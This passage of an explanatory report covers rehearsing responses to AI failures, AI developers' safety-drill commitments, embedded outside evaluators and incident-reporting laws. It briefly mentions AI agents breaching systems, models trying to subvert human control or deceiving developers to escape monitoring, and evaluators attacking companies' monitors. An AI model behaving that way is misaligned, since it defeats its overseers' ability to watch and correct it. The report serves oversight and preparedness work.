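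A statistical model that used the emails' wording and the teams' recorded actions predicted success much better than one that used only the six levels. Given one completed task and one uncompleted task, it would rank the completed one higher about 80% of the time, compared with 54% for the simpler model. Instructors could use such a model to spot a struggling team, but not to predict whether that team would do badly in a real attack, because Borchers and colleagues measured only tasks inside the exercise.

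### Why a convincing session can mislead

Much of what participants discuss comes from the scenario itself. The shop's last inject is a question about who approves a reply to a journalist, so every group will discuss press statements, just as every group in RAND's Robot Insurgency discussed who had attacked. Evaluators should mark each finding as prompted or unprompted. The shop can also leave the journalist out of one session and see whether anyone thinks of the press.

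Agreement between groups is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose four groups play a scenario and all raise the same issue. If only 47% of all possible groups would raise it, four groups chosen at random would still all do so about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). The result therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that at least about 47% of such groups would raise the issue. To raise that figure to 90%, the organisers would need 29 groups in a row to agree. By the same standard, if only one of the four groups raises an issue, as many as 75% of all groups could still raise it.

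Even 47% is generous, because real groups are not random samples. Organisers invite people they know who are free that day, and the same facilitator often runs every session. Players may also be poor substitutes for the people they represent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports that even American players of Intelligence Rising had trouble switching between playing a president of one party and a president of the other.

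Nobody in an exercise loses money or a job, either. The deputy may calmly say that she would stop refunds during a sale, but on a real Saturday she would have to defy the head of sales and perhaps explain it to the owner on Monday. The facilitator can ask when someone last made such a decision and what happened to them. Written authority to stop refunds, signed by the owner, would give the deputy better evidence of what she would do than her own prediction does.

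### Language models as writers and players

Vykopal and colleagues found AI tools useful for limited writing tasks, such as keeping a character's emails in a consistent voice, producing variants of an inject and spotting gaps in a scenario's logic. The tools did not replace people's judgement about what an exercise should achieve or how difficult it should be. They are also trying out a system that suggests marks for players' answers, which a person confirms or changes. They report that early experience suggests it saves a lot of time, but give no figures. They also describe another team's platform, on which AI agents write new injects in response to players' decisions. That team had proposed ways to evaluate the platform but had no results.

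These accounts suggest that models can save work, but they do not compare a model's scenarios with an expert's. The shop can make that comparison itself by giving a model and an experienced colleague the same threat model and asking each for ten injects. Someone removes the names and mixes up the injects, and the facilitator picks ten to use. After the exercises, the shop counts how many of each author's injects revealed a gap that staff later confirmed. With so few injects, only a large difference would mean much, so the shop should keep adding to the count each quarter.

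A model could also play an angry customer, a persistent journalist or a misbehaving AI agent.

A model is a poor substitute for the shop's own staff. If it plays the deputy, it will have read the whole plan, answer immediately and not worry about its boss. Its success might show that the plan is consistent, but not that the real deputy has ever seen it. Running the scenario 100 times does not solve this problem, because the runs share one model's habits. Matching answers from all 100 runs are closer to one independent answer than to 100, so the calculation for random groups does not apply.

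The shop should also be careful about what it gives the model, because a response plan contains emergency contacts and a list of weaknesses. Vykopal and colleagues suggest that smaller models may suit this work, since an organisation can run them on its own machines without sending sensitive data elsewhere.

### When to move to a functional exercise

A tabletop exercise has succeeded when players agree on who decides and the remaining doubts are about whether people can carry out the actions they describe. The next step depends on what is still uncertain.

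| What is uncertain | Next step |
|---|---|
| Players still disagree about who may stop refunds | Change the plan and hold another tabletop exercise |
| Nobody has tried the switch that stops refunds | A drill of that one task, like the timed rollback test |
| Each task works, but nobody has tried them together under pressure | A functional exercise |
| The response depends on the payment company acting at the same time | A joint exercise with its staff |

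The Manchester survey gives some support for moving from discussion to real-time exercises. Only 5 of the 13 respondents who had attended the tabletop exercise said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 24 of the 28 who had attended the real-time one. But the tabletop exercise was mainly for commanders, and most respondents had hands-on roles, so it may have suited them less. It also introduced the casualty plan that the real-time exercise tested a week later.

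The second exercise used the Emergo Train System, a relatively cheap simulation method in which staff manage simulated casualties under time pressure, instead of a full-scale mock disaster. In *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025) concluded from a review that such methods can give many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises. The shop could run an equivalent exercise with a test copy of the agent, invented complaints arriving at the rate of a busy Saturday, and staff who have to find the fault, stop the refunds and reach the payment company by telephone.

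England's health service requires its hospitals to hold a communication exercise every six months, a tabletop exercise every year, and a live exercise and a command-post exercise every three years. A company that changes its AI system every few weeks can't rely on a three-year cycle. Skills may also fade within three years. One Manchester responder panicked for a couple of minutes, then found the card listing the steps to take and set up the control room as practised. The exercise had been only two months earlier, and the responder could not say whether the response would have gone the same way after six months.

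## Checking what developers do, promise and are required to do

The shop can rehearse its response to an AI failure on a Saturday, but it can't test its supplier's training system. It has to judge the supplier from what the supplier, outside evaluators and regulators publish. Journalists, insurers and legislators have the same problem. Five questions cover most of what they need to know.

| Question | An answer that means little | An answer an outsider can check |
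|---|---|---|
| Which stages did anyone test? | "We red-team our models" | A list of stages from data to retirement, with the untested ones marked |
| Who tested them? | "Independent experts" | Their names, who chose them and who paid |
| What access did they have? | "Deep access" | The versions, logs and staff they could reach, and the requests the company refused |
| What changed afterwards? | "We made improvements" | Each finding with its repair and retest, or the name of whoever accepted the risk |
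| Which emergencies did staff rehearse? | "We run regular exercises" | The scenario, the date, the roles that took part and at least one thing that went wrong |

A supplier can promise to practise shutting down the AI agents it provides to a shop, or announce that it has done so. The shop has to rely on the supplier's word until an outsider watches or times a shutdown.

### OpenAI's safety drills, 2023 to 2026

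In December 2023 OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling catastrophic risks from its models. It recommended safety drills at least once a year. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from across the company, would call for the drills, and the Preparedness team would manage them. OpenAI wanted the drills to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies and to test whether staff would still respond correctly under pressure from the company's own business and culture. The shop tests the same thing when its head of sales asks the deputy to keep the agent running.

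The promise was weaker than it looks because the yearly minimum was only a recommendation, and the company's leadership had the final decision on any drill unless the board overruled it.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) lists "Deprioritize safety drills" among its changes. OpenAI explained that it was moving to "a more durable approach of continuously red-teaming" and assessing its safeguards. Sixteen months had passed since the first version, so at the recommended rate there should have been at least one drill. OpenAI did not record in the new version whether any had taken place.

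| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety drills | At least one a year, as a recommendation | Lower priority, with no frequency |
| Outside checks | Independent third parties audit the evaluations | Third parties test a model if OpenAI thinks its release warrants it and testing is "available and feasible" |
| Red-teaming | Mainly of models, with help from outside researchers | Also of corporate, research and product systems, for highly capable models |
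| Emergencies | The Preparedness team can ask for an urgent review | Urgent reviews stay, and on-call staff respond to security incidents around the clock |

The 2025 version is better in some respects. Its examples of possible tests include having red-teamers pretend to be a hostile agent to see whether the monitors catch them, and measuring how long the company takes to block a newly discovered way around a model's refusals. Both tests examine the system as well as the model, but OpenAI does not commit to running either.

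OpenAI's reason for the change is only partly convincing. A yearly drill goes out of date quickly at a company that keeps releasing models, and continuous red-teaming should find more faults in the safeguards. But more red-teaming of OpenAI's monitors would not have revealed that its warning about the Medicare breach would go to a general mailbox.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun revising the framework again after its model Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra had reached that threshold. The drills are the first thing to look for in any later version, because a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems leaves staff little time to work out who is in charge.

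Outsiders also can't be sure who would run a drill. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Whichever account is right, a customer can ask for the name of the person who will run the next drill.

### Anthropic's promise and the wider field

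Anthropic made a similar promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework. In the October 2024 version, it promised to write procedures for pausing training when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, and for responding to security incidents involving model weights and severe weaknesses in released models. It also said, "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios." The 2025 versions kept this wording.

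Anthropic's promise was firmer than OpenAI's 2023 text because it said "will" and named the emergencies. But it set no frequency and did not commit Anthropic to publishing the results, so a single undisclosed exercise could have fulfilled it. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that relies much more on regular public Risk Reports. Customers can't hold Anthropic to a superseded policy, so they should ask what it now commits to rehearse and when it last did so.

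Other companies' policies are not much more precise. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by Lily Stelling and colleagues in December 2025, scored 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The most common gaps included having no numerical limit on acceptable risk and no clear point at which development would stop.

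These scores grade documents, and staff may be better or worse prepared than their company's written policy suggests. But a facilitator can't test whether staff stop training at the right moment if the company has never said when they should stop.

### Practising the shutdown or practising the aftermath

Some companies are rehearsing for a disaster, though perhaps not the part of the response that would limit the damage. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in Axios on 9 October that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through how the public and politicians might react to a catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut people off from banking, the internet or even power and water.

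OpenAI told Curi that it "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through" various scenarios, and that it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment, which doesn't indicate whether it runs such exercises.

Two rehearsals of the same disaster can have almost nothing in common.

| Rehearsing containment | Rehearsing reputation and politics |
|---|---|
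| Who can stop the agents at 3 a.m.? | Who speaks for the company? |
| Which outside systems have they reached? | Whom will the public blame? |
| Whom do we have to warn tonight? | Which laws will Congress consider? |
| How do we know that we have stopped every copy? | Which members of Congress should we brief beforehand? |

The planning that Curi describes belongs mainly in the second column. It concentrates on educating members of Congress, because executives want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a first disaster. Legislators who understand the technology may write better emergency rules, but this planning doesn't help anyone stop an agent. OpenAI's statement is broad enough to include containment exercises, but it gives no scenario, date or result, so it means little by the standard of the five questions.

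OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes containment safeguards that are easier to check. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that document, OpenAI trains models without internet access, automatically halts the work if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

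The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, so they don't include the time staff need to notice a problem that the automatic monitor missed and agree to stop the model. An evaluator could measure that delay with an unannounced test like the shop's.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models that companies gave them. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it gave outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outsiders assessed GPT-5 for abilities such as deception, laboratory planning and hacking.

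Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo does this kind of work and stands to gain from more of it, but the argument is sound. For example, the refund agent's answers would never have shown that the payment tool would refund an order twice.

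Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work within a company and use some of its internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

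METR's first big report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), showed how much these terms matter. It examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR says Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this assessment, not just information in the narrow categories. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that much of the supporting evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

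Access also let METR disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with its own task. The details below come from their announcements and from OpenAI's descriptions, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length. (He is the blogger thezvi.)

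| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then possibly its monitors | Saved versions of the model, training episodes and monitoring records | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays |
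| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected tests | A public report on released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Interpretability researchers using Goodfire's own platform | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

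Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses the pilot's conditions. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI granted or declined. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although an internal agent carried out the Medicare breach. But the unredacted report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can challenge the company's leadership.

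OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says the current arrangement does not provide it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements.

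There has been progress, but the criticism is also valid. If Apollo's six people work full time, they will spend about 500 working days at OpenAI, compared with 18 for the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach. However, an employee who has noticed something alarming may hesitate if they must first become an approved contact. And if staff routinely ignore an alarm, an outsider would learn this from internal messages.

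Companies have some reason to be cautious about giving evaluators deep access, because each evaluator who has it gives attackers another way in. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Companies can reasonably respond by limiting what information leaves their premises, but limiting which employees an evaluator may meet does much less for security.

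Evaluators have tested developers' internal monitoring as well as their models. For a study published in March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring. For a similar study published in October, one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. Both studies found previously unknown weaknesses.

None of the four tasks at OpenAI, as the companies describe them, includes watching staff handle an emergency. METR's role at Anthropic covers incidents and company practices, so METR could ask to observe an exercise there. An evaluator who timed the exercise and had the list of people on duty would learn how quickly staff respond, which months of studying a model's training data can't show.

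### What the law requires

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Providers must evaluate these models, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Providers must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

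A voluntary code of practice spells out how companies can meet these duties. Most of the large American developers signed its safety chapter, but Meta did not. Signatories agree to security testing and to using "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone suitable. They also agree to file a first incident report within two days of learning that a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

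California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, works mainly through disclosure. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to subjects including "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents" and using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

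The definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent breaking into a government website without hurting anyone would probably not count.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state then amended it to follow California's law closely. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, which is shorter than California's.

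| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Adversarial testing of the model, with outside evaluators under the code | Publish how the company assesses catastrophic risk and uses third parties | Similar to California |
| Incident response | Track and report incidents, and consider corrective measures | Publish how the company identifies and responds to incidents | Similar to California |
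| First report | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours |
| Tabletop or functional exercise | Not required | Not required | Not required |

A company can therefore comply with all three without ever rehearsing its response. The reporting deadlines are still a reason to rehearse, because staff who have never decided what counts as an incident may use up most of a 72-hour deadline arguing about it.

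California's law makes a voluntary promise more serious because a large developer has to comply with its own published framework. If the framework includes a yearly exercise and the developer skips it, the developer risks a penalty of up to $1 million. This rule may also discourage companies from making the promise at all. A developer can drop an exercise by publishing the changed framework and a justification within 30 days, so comparing versions is still worthwhile.

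Buyers can ask for more than the law requires. The shop could require its supplier to join one exercise a year, report what the exercise changed, and keep an emergency number that reaches someone who can suspend the model. It should then test the number with an unannounced call on a Saturday evening.
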